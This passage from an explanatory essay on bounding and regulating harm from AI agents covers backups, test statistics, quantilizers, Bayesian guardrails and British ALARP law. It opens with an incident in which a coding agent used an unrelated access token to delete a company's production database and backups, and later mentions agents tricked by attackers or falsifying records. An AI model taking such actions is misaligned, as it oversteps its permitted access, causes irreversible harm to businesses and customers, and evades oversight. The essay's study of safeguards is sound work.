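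PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, fared worse. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume on Railway, and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions.

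The agent deleted PocketOS's production database with one command, in nine seconds. Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the database, so they were lost too. The newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

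Railway eventually restored the data and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, PocketOS survived because Railway had kept a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

Another customer later asked for the same help after accidentally deleting a database's contents with a command inside the database. Railway replied in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the cases were very different, because its safeguards covered the deletion of whole volumes.

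### What a safety case may subtract

All three companies got their data back, but only Replit had documented how to recover it beforehand. If PocketOS had written a safety case the day before the deletion, it could have relied on only a three-month-old backup.

A worst-case bound on harm may subtract only losses that are guaranteed to be recovered. The developer has to name the means of recovery, show that the agent can't disable it, and test that it works. Suppose an agent places a $50,000 order that the company doesn't want. Suppliers may refund 75% of the price on average, but if this supplier's contract guarantees only 20%, the bound should include a loss of $40,000, and even that figure assumes the supplier can pay.

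For backups, the guarantee depends on timing. Suppose the shop copies its orders every b hours to an account that the agent can't reach, takes up to d hours to notice damage and needs up to r hours to restore a copy. The damage then affects at most

b + d + r

hours of trading. With hourly copies, two hours to notice and four to restore, that is seven hours. If the shop takes at most 25 orders an hour, it could lose up to 175 orders.

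The formula works only if a copy from before the damage still exists when the shop notices. If the shop keeps copies for W hours, b + d must not exceed W. If the shop keeps copies for seven days and staff discover that an agent has been corrupting records for eight, every remaining copy contains the corruption. The restoration time r must also hold when several systems need restoring at once.

Even permission to restore a backup can be dangerous. According to Railway's documentation, restoring a backup removes any newer ones. An agent with this permission could destroy a week of good backups by restoring an old one.

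### Carelessness and late detection

A critic might say that people become careless when harm is easy to undo. A worst-case bound already allows for a careless agent, but it can become invalid if people carelessly give the agent more access. For example, a company that trusts its backups might let an agent into systems it would otherwise have kept closed. The agent could then leak customers' data, which no backup can repair. Grigorev admits having been "overly reliant" on the agent. A company should therefore recalculate the bound whenever it gives an agent more access, and include the cost of repairs, which can be considerable if repairs are needed every day.

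Late detection is a more serious problem. Staff notice a missing database quickly because the systems that use it stop working. But if an agent changes the bank details in a supplier's record, they may not notice until the supplier complains about an unpaid invoice, and by then the money may be gone. Even a dramatic failure can go unnoticed until a short recovery window has closed. If a company closes at weekends, a 48-hour window that starts on Friday afternoon ends before the company reopens.

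The developer therefore needs evidence for d, as well as for the limits. The shop could plant a harmless error in its records and time how long staff take to find it, though one quick discovery wouldn't establish a maximum. Automatic checks that run every hour would give a firmer figure for the kinds of damage they can detect. For damage that might go unnoticed indefinitely, the shop should subtract nothing, and either cap the action that could cause it or hold that action until someone has checked it.

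## Bounds on the probability and the expected size of harm

A worst-case bound does not depend on how often the agent errs. The refund agent's caps limit wrongful refunds to $10,000 a day, whether it errs constantly or once a year. A shop that has tested its agent thoroughly may want to claim less harm than that, and it can do so by making a claim about probability. Such a claim depends on how the agent behaves, so it needs evidence that the worst-case claim does not.

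### Expected harm and its factors

To calculate expected harm (the probability-weighted average), Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the US Federal Reserve system, adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt it would fail to recover and by the amount owed. For an agent, the formula becomes

expected harm = probability of a harmful act × severity × exposure

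Severity means the share of the exposure that is lost for good. Suppose the refund agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying a wrongful refund of $250, and the shop recovers 20% of such losses on average. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.8 × $250, or $0.20. Nagaraj and Lee split the recovery rate into the chance that staff notice the damage in time and the chance that they can then repair it. If the shop notices half of its wrongful refunds in time and reverses 40% of those, it recovers 20% overall.

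The risk of harm grows with the number of steps, like the risk of an error in a world model. If each step has a probability h of being harmful and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T

With h at 0.1%, Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives a risk of 9.5% for 100 steps and 18% for 200. Doubling the number of steps therefore slightly less than doubles the risk, although they write that it more than doubles it. If the steps aren't independent, the true risk could be higher or lower, but it can't exceed h × T, which is 10% for 100 steps, so a cautious developer would use that bound instead.

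Multiplying averages also underestimates expected harm if the three factors rise together. An attacker may simultaneously make a harmful act more likely, give the agent access to more accounts and hide the evidence that staff need for repairs. Nagaraj and Lee simulated an agent that came under attack in 3% of its sessions. The agent's expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the three averages, and attacks caused 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. They chose the inputs for illustration, so 2.1 isn't an estimate for any real agent.

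A cap on harm avoids this problem. If no run can cause more than M in harm, the expected harm per run is at most M times the probability of a harmful run, however much exposure and recovery vary. The developer then has to estimate only that probability.

### What 3,000 clean test runs can show

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 3,000 complaints and the agent never pays a wrongful refund. Each run deals with one complaint and can pay at most one refund. If the true rate of harmful runs is p, the chance of a clean result in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

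p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. For 3,000 runs, p is about 0.1%. If the agent's true rate were higher than that, the shop would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper limit. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

With the $250 cap, the expected loss is then at most about $0.25 a run, or $10 a day at 40 runs, which is a thousandth of the worst-case bound. The $10 figure holds even if errors in daily use tend to fall on the same day, because expected losses add up whether or not the errors are independent.

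The same test supports very different claims depending on the cap:

| Most that one harmful run can cost | Limit on expected loss per run | Limit per day at 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $0.025 | $1 |
| $250 | $0.25 | $10 |
| $1 million | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| No cap | None | None |

The last row follows because a clean test can't rule out rare failures. An agent with a 1-in-100,000 chance per run of a disastrous error would pass the 3,000-run test 97% of the time. If the error costs $10 million, the expected loss is $100 a run. If there is no limit on what the error could cost, there is no limit on the expected loss either. More testing can't set one, because any finite number of clean runs leaves some nonzero failure rate possible.

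The shop can cut its limit on expected harm from $10 a day to $1 either by passing 30,000 tests instead of 3,000 or by lowering the refund cap to $25. Lowering the cap takes much less work, but the agent could then no longer pay most refunds. Testing alone soon becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls.

A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, or $16 a day. If the shop then corrected the agent's instructions, it would have to repeat the whole test with new complaints, not just rerun the one that went wrong, because the corrected agent may behave differently on the other 2,999 too.

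### Attackers, changed conditions and correlated errors

The calculation assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble runs in actual use. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shares the doubts about testing described earlier and adds that attackers may try things the testers didn't think of.

Attacks are the largest source of error in the expected-loss estimate because attackers choose the agent's inputs. If someone finds a message that always tricks the agent into paying a wrongful refund, the estimate of $10 a day no longer holds, whatever the test results were, and the shop can rely only on the $10,000 cap. The shop should therefore state whether its claim about expected harm covers attacks. If it does, the shop also needs to estimate how often attacks succeed.

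A change in the mix of complaints can raise the expected loss even if every customer is honest. Suppose the shop starts selling furniture, and the agent wrongly pays a refund on every furniture complaint. If those complaints make up 5% of runs, the expected loss could reach $500 a day.

Correlated errors make a test look larger than it is. The shop might have produced its 3,000 complaints by rewording 100 real ones 30 times each. If the agent always handles all 30 versions of a complaint the same way, the shop has run only 100 independent tests. The upper limit is then about 3%, or nearly $300 a day.

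### How often tested agents break rules, and how badly

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the first two factors of the expected-harm formula. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. The first set came from the airline part of τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. The study used 26 of that part's 50 tasks because the other 24 had errors such as wrong answer keys. The second set, GAIA, has 165 general tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and writing code.

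An older model, GPT-4o, checked the record of each run for violations. For the airline tasks, these included refunding the wrong amount, cancelling a booking without the customer's consent and skipping an identity check. Each run with a violation got a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation. Rabanser and colleagues then multiplied the share of runs with a violation by the average weight of those runs.

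The Princeton study reports separate results for each agent, including *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Released | Runs with a violation | Average severity weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 64% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.1% | 0.63 | 0.03 |
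| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.4% | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The newer models broke rules about a tenth as often as Claude 3 Haiku, but their violations were only slightly milder on average. The two GPT models differ by one or two runs in a hundred, which is too few to mean much. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages both sets of tasks, the share of runs with a violation ranges from 1% to 33% across the 15 agents. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline tasks, which is a reason against deploying a refund agent without a cap.

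Rabanser and colleagues describe safety as "bounded severity when failures occur", but their severity figures can't serve as a bound on harm. The weights have a maximum only because the scoring scale has one. The judge's instructions put lost data near the top of the scale and a wrong output near the bottom, so a deleted database can get a weight of 1 and a wrong output 0.25. Four wrong outputs would then count as much as one deleted database, though a company would consider the deletion far worse.

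The tests also limit the damage that anyone can observe. An agent that can only change simulated airline bookings can't leak a real customer's records. Some harms may also be too rare to appear. If a harm never occurred in five runs of each of 26 tasks, it could still occur in up to about 2.3% of runs, at 95% confidence. That is the best case, in which all 130 runs are independent. If an agent always did the same thing on all five runs of a task, the limit would be about 11%.

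The study left out attacks, and it notes that using a language model as the judge introduces its own errors. Its overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. A developer could use results like these to estimate how often an agent breaks rules in ordinary use, but would have to get the maximum severity from the limiter.

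### Residual-risk scores

Some researchers try to combine all the relevant factors into one number for the risk that remains after controls. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, trace how a failure passes through a system, for example from a corrupted document to a bad decision on a loan. They then score each path as

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / K

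Reachability is how easily the threat can get to the system, exploitability is how feasible the attack is, and amplification is how far the damage spreads. K, which measures how well the controls work, is the probability of a catastrophe within a chosen period without the controls, divided by the probability with them. Karim and colleagues calculate both probabilities from a model in which the system moves between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic.

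Deriving K this way is better than asking an expert to rate the controls from one to ten. In the example of a warehouse robot, K is 1.53, because the controls cut the probability of catastrophe from about 77% to 51%. For an agent that processes loan documents, K is 1.34, and the probability falls from about 30% to 22%. Both examples cover a period of only three-quarters of a second, so these are not realistic failure rates.

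The robot's final score is about 2.56 million and the loan agent's is about 0.97 million. Karim and colleagues warn that these scores don't measure money or physical damage and should be used only for comparison. The scores can help a developer decide which control to improve first. For example, weakening detection raised the loan agent's score the most. But nobody can check a score of 0.97 million against a limit of $10,000 a day. The formula also treats the factors it multiplies as independent, so it would understate the risk if an attack raised several at once.

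Karim and colleagues also varied the uncertain inputs in 5,000 simulations. The robot's average score hardly changed, but 5% of the simulations gave scores above 6.77 million. An average can look acceptable even if the bad cases are much worse, and banks have standard ways of measuring how bad those cases are.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The 99% value at risk is the loss that a company stays at or below on 99% of days. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of days. For any level τ,

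ES(τ) = (1/(1 − τ)) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from τ to 1

so expected shortfall averages the value at risk over every level from τ upwards.

Suppose the refund agent loses nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and $10,000 on the remaining one. Its expected loss is $10 a day. The 99% value at risk is zero, because the shop loses nothing on more than 99% of days. The worst 1% is ten days, one of which costs $10,000, so the 99% expected shortfall is $1,000. If the bad day cost $10 million instead, the value at risk would still be zero, but the expected shortfall would rise to $1 million.

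The value at risk for a company's agents as a group can also exceed the sum of their individual values at risk. Twenty such agents each have a value at risk of zero, but if they fail independently, at least one fails on about 2% of days, so the group's value at risk is $10,000. Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall to set limits on an agent's harm because a group's expected shortfall can't exceed the sum of its members' expected shortfalls.

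Expected shortfall can show how much a fleet of agents gains from not failing together. In this table, each agent still loses $10,000 on one day in 1,000.

| Agents | 99% expected shortfall if agents fail independently | 99% expected shortfall if all fail on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 | About $10,200 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | About $44,000 | $1 million |

The expected loss for 1,000 agents is $10,000 a day in both columns. If the agents fail independently, the expected shortfall per agent drops from $1,000 to about $44 as the fleet grows, but if they all fail together it stays at $1,000. Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general version of this result for agents that share one underlying model. A fault in the model can affect every agent at once, so adding more agents doesn't reduce that part of the risk per agent.

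The shop can also use its clean test to bound the 99% expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst 1% of days. Losses can't be negative, so this average can't be more than 100 times the average over all days. An expected loss of at most $10 a day therefore means a 99% expected shortfall of at most $1,000. For the worst 0.1% of days, the same argument gives a bound of $10,000, which the cap already guarantees, so the 3,000 clean runs don't improve on it.

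### Quantilizers

The calculations so far estimate how often a given agent errs. Another approach is to design the agent so that it can't be much more dangerous than something people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for such an agent, called a quantilizer.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which says how likely a trusted person would be to take each possible action. It ranks the actions by how well they seem to achieve the goal, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. With q at 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. Taylor proved that, for any cost that is never negative,

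expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Throwing away 90% of the distribution makes each remaining action ten times as likely as before, so no action can become more than ten times as likely.

Suppose a trusted clerk might answer a complaint in any of 1,000 equally likely ways, one of which loses the shop $250. The clerk's expected loss is $0.25. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses at random among the 100 answers that rank highest. If the ranking is faulty and the bad answer is among them, its probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the expected loss rises to $2.50. An agent that always took the top-ranked answer might choose the bad one every time and lose $250 on each complaint.

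The bound holds however bad the ranking is, so the developer doesn't need a complete description of what people want. It also limits indirect harm. An agent told only to do well enough might build another agent that pursues the goal without restraint. A quantilizer would hardly ever do this, because a trusted person hardly ever would. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee on harm achieves the goal better.

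The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. The shop could estimate a clerk's expected loss from past records, but those records may not include a rare and very expensive mistake. A clean test has the same problem, and a cap on losses solves both. The clerk must also be trustworthy in the situation the agent faces. If an attacker has a message that fools clerks half the time, a 0.1-quantilizer might be fooled by it every time.

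MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster takes five steps, and a clerk would take each step only one time in ten. The clerk would complete all five once in 100,000 attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately could put all five steps in its top 10% and complete the sequence every time. This is a serious limitation for agents, which typically take many steps. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would avoid it, but then the developer needs to know how likely a trusted person would be to carry out each plan.

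Developers can do something similar with a language model by generating ten answers and keeping the one that scores best. No answer is then more than ten times as likely as it would be if the model generated only one. But the base distribution is now the model's own, so somebody still has to show that the model's ordinary behaviour is safe.

### Bounding the probability of harm as the agent runs

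*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses theories of how the world works to estimate the probability of harm from each action before the agent takes it, and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. A quantilizer needs a trusted base instead of these theories.

The guardrail evaluates many theories, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how likely an action is to cause harm. Every theory starts with a prior probability, which the guardrail raises or lowers according to how well the theory predicts the data. Bengio and colleagues use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible instead of averaging the theories' predictions, because the true theory could be in a minority.

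Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 0.9%, so a guardrail that used the average and allowed up to 5% risk would accept the action. The cautious guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the running total of probabilities, including its own. With α at 0.05, it keeps A and B, estimates the risk at 2% and accepts the action. With α at 0.005, it also keeps C, estimates the risk at 60% and rejects the action.

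Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. While it does, the highest chance of harm predicted by any theory in the set is at least as high as the true chance, even if conditions change over time. They also prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed source, where a single cautious theory eventually gives a valid upper limit, but they don't establish how much data that takes.

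A test of the guardrails used a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and an unusually high reward causes an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, all equally likely at the start. A 95% guarantee would therefore need α below about 0.00005. With very low values of α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as simply averaging the theories.

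Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed often when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per action. Games lasted up to 25 steps, and a 10% chance of harm at each step gives about a 93% chance of at least one harm over 25 steps (1 − 0.9^25). A limit on the probability of harm per action can therefore permit a very high probability of harm over a whole deployment. If the refund agent took 40 actions a day with a 1% chance of harm each, the chance of at least one harmful act per day would be about 33%.

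The main criticism of this approach is that it requires the true theory to be among those the guardrail uses. Bengio and colleagues state this condition themselves. In the game they could meet it by listing all 1,024 possibilities, but nobody can list every theory of how customers, suppliers and attackers behave. If the true theory is missing, the guardrail may end up relying on one that predicts everyday events well but is wrong about a rare disaster. Hatfield-Dodds's objection to proofs that depend on a world model also applies, although using many models is safer than using one.

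A second difficulty is that harm may go unrecorded. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the records show harm, and the two agree as long as the records are accurate. An agent that could falsify the records could cause harm that the second theory would not count. Bengio and colleagues point out that a sufficiently cautious guardrail would continue to consider both theories, so it could block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

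They also list several problems to solve before the guardrail could protect a real agent. A neural network would probably have to estimate the probabilities, because exact calculation is feasible only in very small examples. The network's errors could make the bound invalid, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

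## ALARP and when a bounded risk is low enough

A developer who has established a harm bound and estimated the expected harm must still decide whether both are low enough. British safety law has a test for this called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the money, time or effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

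### From a mine road to a general duty

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. A miner's widow had sued the Board after part of an underground road gave way and killed her husband. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. An owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

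Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse to act only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

Parliament put the same test at the centre of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their employees, and anyone else their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the Act's main enforcer, considers that this duty and ALARP call for the same test.

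The test deliberately favours safety. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it saves. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

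Most employers never do this calculation, because HSE normally accepts established good practice as enough. But a new technology may have none, and its users then have to compare risk and cost from first principles. Companies that deploy AI agents are mostly in this position.

### Three regions of risk

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. If a risk is unacceptable, HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, save in exceptional cases. People put up with a tolerable risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, as long as it is ALARP and somebody reviews it periodically. A broadly acceptable risk is trivial by everyday standards. HSE has suggested these boundaries for risks of death:

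| Boundary | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this, for a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above this, for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below this, for either | 1 in 1 million |
| Unacceptable above this, for one accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |

HSE describes these figures as guidelines. The upper limits for individuals rarely matter in practice, because the risks in most British industries are far below them. In 1999/2000 a construction worker's yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000, and a service worker's was about 1 in 389,000. The figure for 50 deaths comes from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those plants just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

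An employer's duty to reduce a risk doesn't end when the risk falls in a lower region. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, which the nuclear regulator issued to its inspectors in October 2025, separates whether a risk is ALARP from whether it is acceptable. A risk can still be unacceptable when it is ALARP because nothing more can reasonably be done about it. A broadly acceptable risk isn't ALARP if the employer has ignored a cheap improvement.

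### How much is "grossly" more

The courts have never set a ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula for one. Its inspectors have rules of thumb that date from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, a measure may have to cost more than three times its benefit before an employer can refuse it. For risks to the public, the factor is about two if the risk is low and ten if it is high.

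HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. At HSE's 2003 values, which include about £1.3 million for each death prevented, eliminating the explosion would be worth £9,283. Because so many people could die at once, HSE multiplies this figure by up to ten, so the company might have to spend about £93,000.

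The employer can count lost production as a cost but must subtract any savings from the measure. Whether the employer can afford the measure is irrelevant. A cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk, and HSE won't accept one as the only argument that a risk is ALARP.

### A ceiling and the duty beneath it

A developer meets a harm bound by keeping harm below it. Under ALARP, the developer would also have to make every reasonable further reduction.

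British rules on hazardous substances used to combine an upper limit with ALARP explicitly. The rules in force in 2001 set a maximum exposure limit for some of the most harmful substances. Employers had to keep workers' exposure below that limit and reduce it as far below as was reasonably practicable.

Suppose the shop's refund agent can pay out up to $10,000 a day but has never needed to pay more than $4,000. The shop could add a daily limit of $5,000 in a few minutes and halve the worst case. If it didn't, the original bound would still be true, but the shop could hardly claim that its risk was as low as reasonably practicable.

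Unlike a harm bound, ALARP also doesn't limit how bad an accident can be. An employer can do everything reasonable and still have an accident. The chemical company in HSE's example could spend its £93,000, find no other measure worth taking, and still run a plant that might kill 20 people.

A duty to keep reducing risk can also go too far. John Fingleton, who led a review of nuclear regulation for the British government, argues that ALARP has sometimes become a ratchet. Fingleton (2025), *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, gives the example of expensive air filters added to a reactor design, which cut emissions by an amount equal to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Fingleton mostly blames how companies and regulators apply the test. Some companies, for example, would rather pay for another safety measure than argue with the regulator.

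Fingleton recommends replacing "gross disproportion" with a test of what is proportionate, and notes that the case law is inconsistent. In the Supreme Court, Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Fingleton also wants regulators to presume that a broadly acceptable risk is ALARP unless there are compelling reasons not to. Meeting a numerical threshold would then usually be enough, as it is with a harm bound. HSE announced in 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind the three regions.

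### An $80 check on the refund agent

Suppose the shop could pay someone $80 a day to check every refund before the money goes out, and this person would catch every wrongful one. According to the shop's tests, the expected loss without this check is at most $10 a day, and the caps limit the worst-case loss to $10,000 a day.

The check costs eight times as much as the expected loss it prevents, so the shop could refuse it if the right factor is two or three, but not if it is ten. But the check costs less than 1% of the worst-case loss it might prevent, and refusing it looks reckless on that measure.

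British practice normally starts from the expected loss. ONR describes multiplying the likelihood of an accident by the harm it would do, and HSE does the same for the chemical plant. At HSE's values, the explosion would do about £37 million of harm, but the calculation starts from an expected loss of £9,283. HSE considers the severity of the explosion again only when it chooses the disproportion factor. By this method the shop could probably refuse the check, because a loss of $10,000 is hardly severe enough to justify a factor of ten.

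However, the $10 figure comes from tests without attackers. Suppose that an attacker occasionally takes the full $10,000 in a day:

| Assumption | Expected saving per day | Cost divided by saving | Required at a factor of 3? | Required at a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | $10 | 8 | No | Yes |
| One successful attack in 1,000 days | About $20 | 4 | No | Yes |
| One successful attack in 250 days | About $50 | 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
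| The worst case every day | $10,000 | 0.008 | Yes | Yes |

At a factor of three, the shop has to pay for the check if attacks succeed on more than about one day in 600. It has no good way to know whether they will. *Reducing risks, protecting people* sets out a procedure for this situation. The less HSE knows about how likely an event is, the more weight it puts on the consequences, and in the extreme case it assumes that the event will happen.

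This gives the shop a reason to take the $10,000 seriously, but not to budget as if it would lose that much every day. HSE reports the criticism that decisions based on worst cases can be unrealistic and make safety disproportionately expensive. The shop would do better to state how often it assumes attacks succeed and show how the conclusion changes with that assumption. HSE usually expects this kind of sensitivity analysis from a company that wants to reject a measure as too expensive.

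The shop should also consider partial measures, such as checking refunds only after the day's total reaches $3,000. If that happened on one ordinary day in 20, the check would cost at most $4 a day on average, and it would cut the worst case from $10,000 to $3,000. Even with only one successful attack in 1,000 days, that reduction would save about $7 a day on average, so ALARP would require this version whichever factor the shop used.

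### Who bears the risk and who gains

Applying ALARP to refunds is only an analogy. The 1974 Act concerns health, safety and welfare, though some related regulations also cover environmental damage. No law requires a shop to make its refund losses ALARP. If the shop is risking only its own money, it can reasonably decline to spend $80 to save $10.

The bias towards safety makes more sense when one party would pay for the precaution and another would suffer the harm. In the Edwards case, the Board would have paid to secure the road, but it was the miner who died. An agent that controls machinery in a British warehouse could likewise injure workers, and ALARP would then apply as law.

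The refund agent's access to customer records falls between these cases. The agent saves the shop wages, but customers bear most of the harm if it discloses their orders. If the shop counted only its own losses, it might decide that almost no protection was worth buying. Under ALARP, an employer must count harm to the public as well as to its own staff. HSE's upper limit is also ten times stricter for the public than for workers, because others impose the risk on them.

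A measure can also move harm from one group to another. HSE gives the example of a fan that protects workers by blowing fumes into the street, where the added risk to the public counts against the benefit. Similarly, a very low refund cap would protect the shop partly by making customers wait for money it owes them.

Wider benefits are harder to include in an ALARP judgement. Fingleton complains that regulators can't consider the carbon emissions that a new nuclear plant would prevent, and argues that the government should decide how much nuclear risk is tolerable because the answer depends on what society values. An AI company could make a similar complaint about the benefits of its models. But it would be a poor judge of those benefits, since it earns money from every deployment and most of the people at risk have no say in the decision.

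### When the severity seems unlimited

The ALARP calculation needs a finite estimate of harm. If a measure reduces the yearly probability of an accident by Δp, and the accident would do harm worth S, the measure's expected benefit is

Δp × S

The employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is more than F times its benefit, where F is the disproportion factor. Feakins and colleagues observe that if deploying an AI model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Every measure that reduced the probability at all would then have an infinite benefit, so no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding precautions. The calculation also couldn't show which measures to take first, because their benefits would all be infinite.

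Feakins and colleagues think that ALARP eases the problem because whoever owns the risk can decide that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, and deploy the system anyway. This fails as arithmetic, because cost can't be meaningfully compared with improvement when severity is infinite.

ALARP is still useful for questioning developers. ONR regards the test as mainly qualitative and reduces it to two questions: what more could the company do, and why shouldn't it do it? A developer can answer both without putting a price on extinction. A developer that had skipped a cheap and effective precaution would struggle to answer the second.

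The reply also doesn't address whether the risk is tolerable in the first place. HSE holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. If existential catastrophe is one of them, the activity belongs in the unacceptable region, and showing that the risk is ALARP wouldn't be enough to permit it. It also seems wrong for the risk owner to make this decision if it is the company that profits from deployment.

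Another option is to choose a large but finite value for S. Eight billion deaths at HSE's 2003 value come to about £10.7 quadrillion. A measure that cut the probability of extinction by one in a million would then be worth about £10.7 billion, but if the true reduction were one in a billion, it would be worth only £10.7 million. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart.

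The value per death is also doubtful at this scale. HSE derives it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. A value of £1 million, for example, means an average person would pay about £10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. This is a poor guide to what people would pay to prevent the death of everyone, and it leaves out future generations.

### Fixed risk thresholds

A regulator could set a limit on the catastrophe's probability instead of putting a price on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines this option. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. In American aviation, for instance, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

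A company that commits to a numerical risk threshold in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting more risk when it wants to release a product. But the company has to estimate the risk to compare it with the threshold, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. A strict threshold would also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A developer can test a model's abilities more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But setting capability thresholds this way still requires estimating how much risk comes with each ability, so much of the uncertainty remains.

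Setting a risk threshold means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should matter and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with thresholds, but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define them. Giving regulators that role seems right, since the public bears much of the risk.

For the worst outcomes, even a legitimate threshold might be impossible to check. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that killed eight billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant its figure to apply to accidents that large, and no amount of testing could show that an AI model met such a limit.

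Like a harm bound, a threshold used alone gives a developer just below it no reason to reduce the risk further. HSE's framework addresses this by requiring risks below the limit to be ALARP, and a regulator could do the same for AI. Weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it would work for an agent with a real harm bound, because S could not exceed the bound. A general-purpose frontier model has no such bound, so the result would depend on how much probability its developer assigned to the worst outcomes.

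## Safety integrity levels and how dependable the limits must be

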